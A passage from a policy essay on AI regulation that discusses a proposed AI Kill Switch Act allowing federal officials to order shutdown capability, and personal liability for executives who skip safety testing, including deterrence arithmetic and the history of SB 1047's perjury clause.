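Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July. It would let the federal cybersecurity agency order developers to install a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. CyberScoop cautions that this won't be a simple fix, and an opinion article in the Washington Examiner (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would cause a disaster. An emergency switch would also do little to deter a company from skipping tests if officials used it only after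 something had gone badly wrong.

**Personal liability for executives** would apply to the people who decide when to release a model. If an executive earns a $2 million bonus for launching on time and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, a personal fine of just over $8 million would outweigh the bonus. A fine on the company would have to exceed $1.6 billion to outweigh the middle estimate of the value of a two-week head start.

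Senator Wiener's SB 1047 originally required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. He removed the criminal penalty in August 2024, after opponents warned that developers could go to prison over honest mistakes. Wiener said they had misrepresented the bill, and perjury does require a deliberate lie. A more serious problem is that executives who fear prosecution may avoid asking for test results they would rather not know. A law could counter this by making a named executive responsible for ensuring the tests take place, but it would also have to stop the company from paying the executive's fine.
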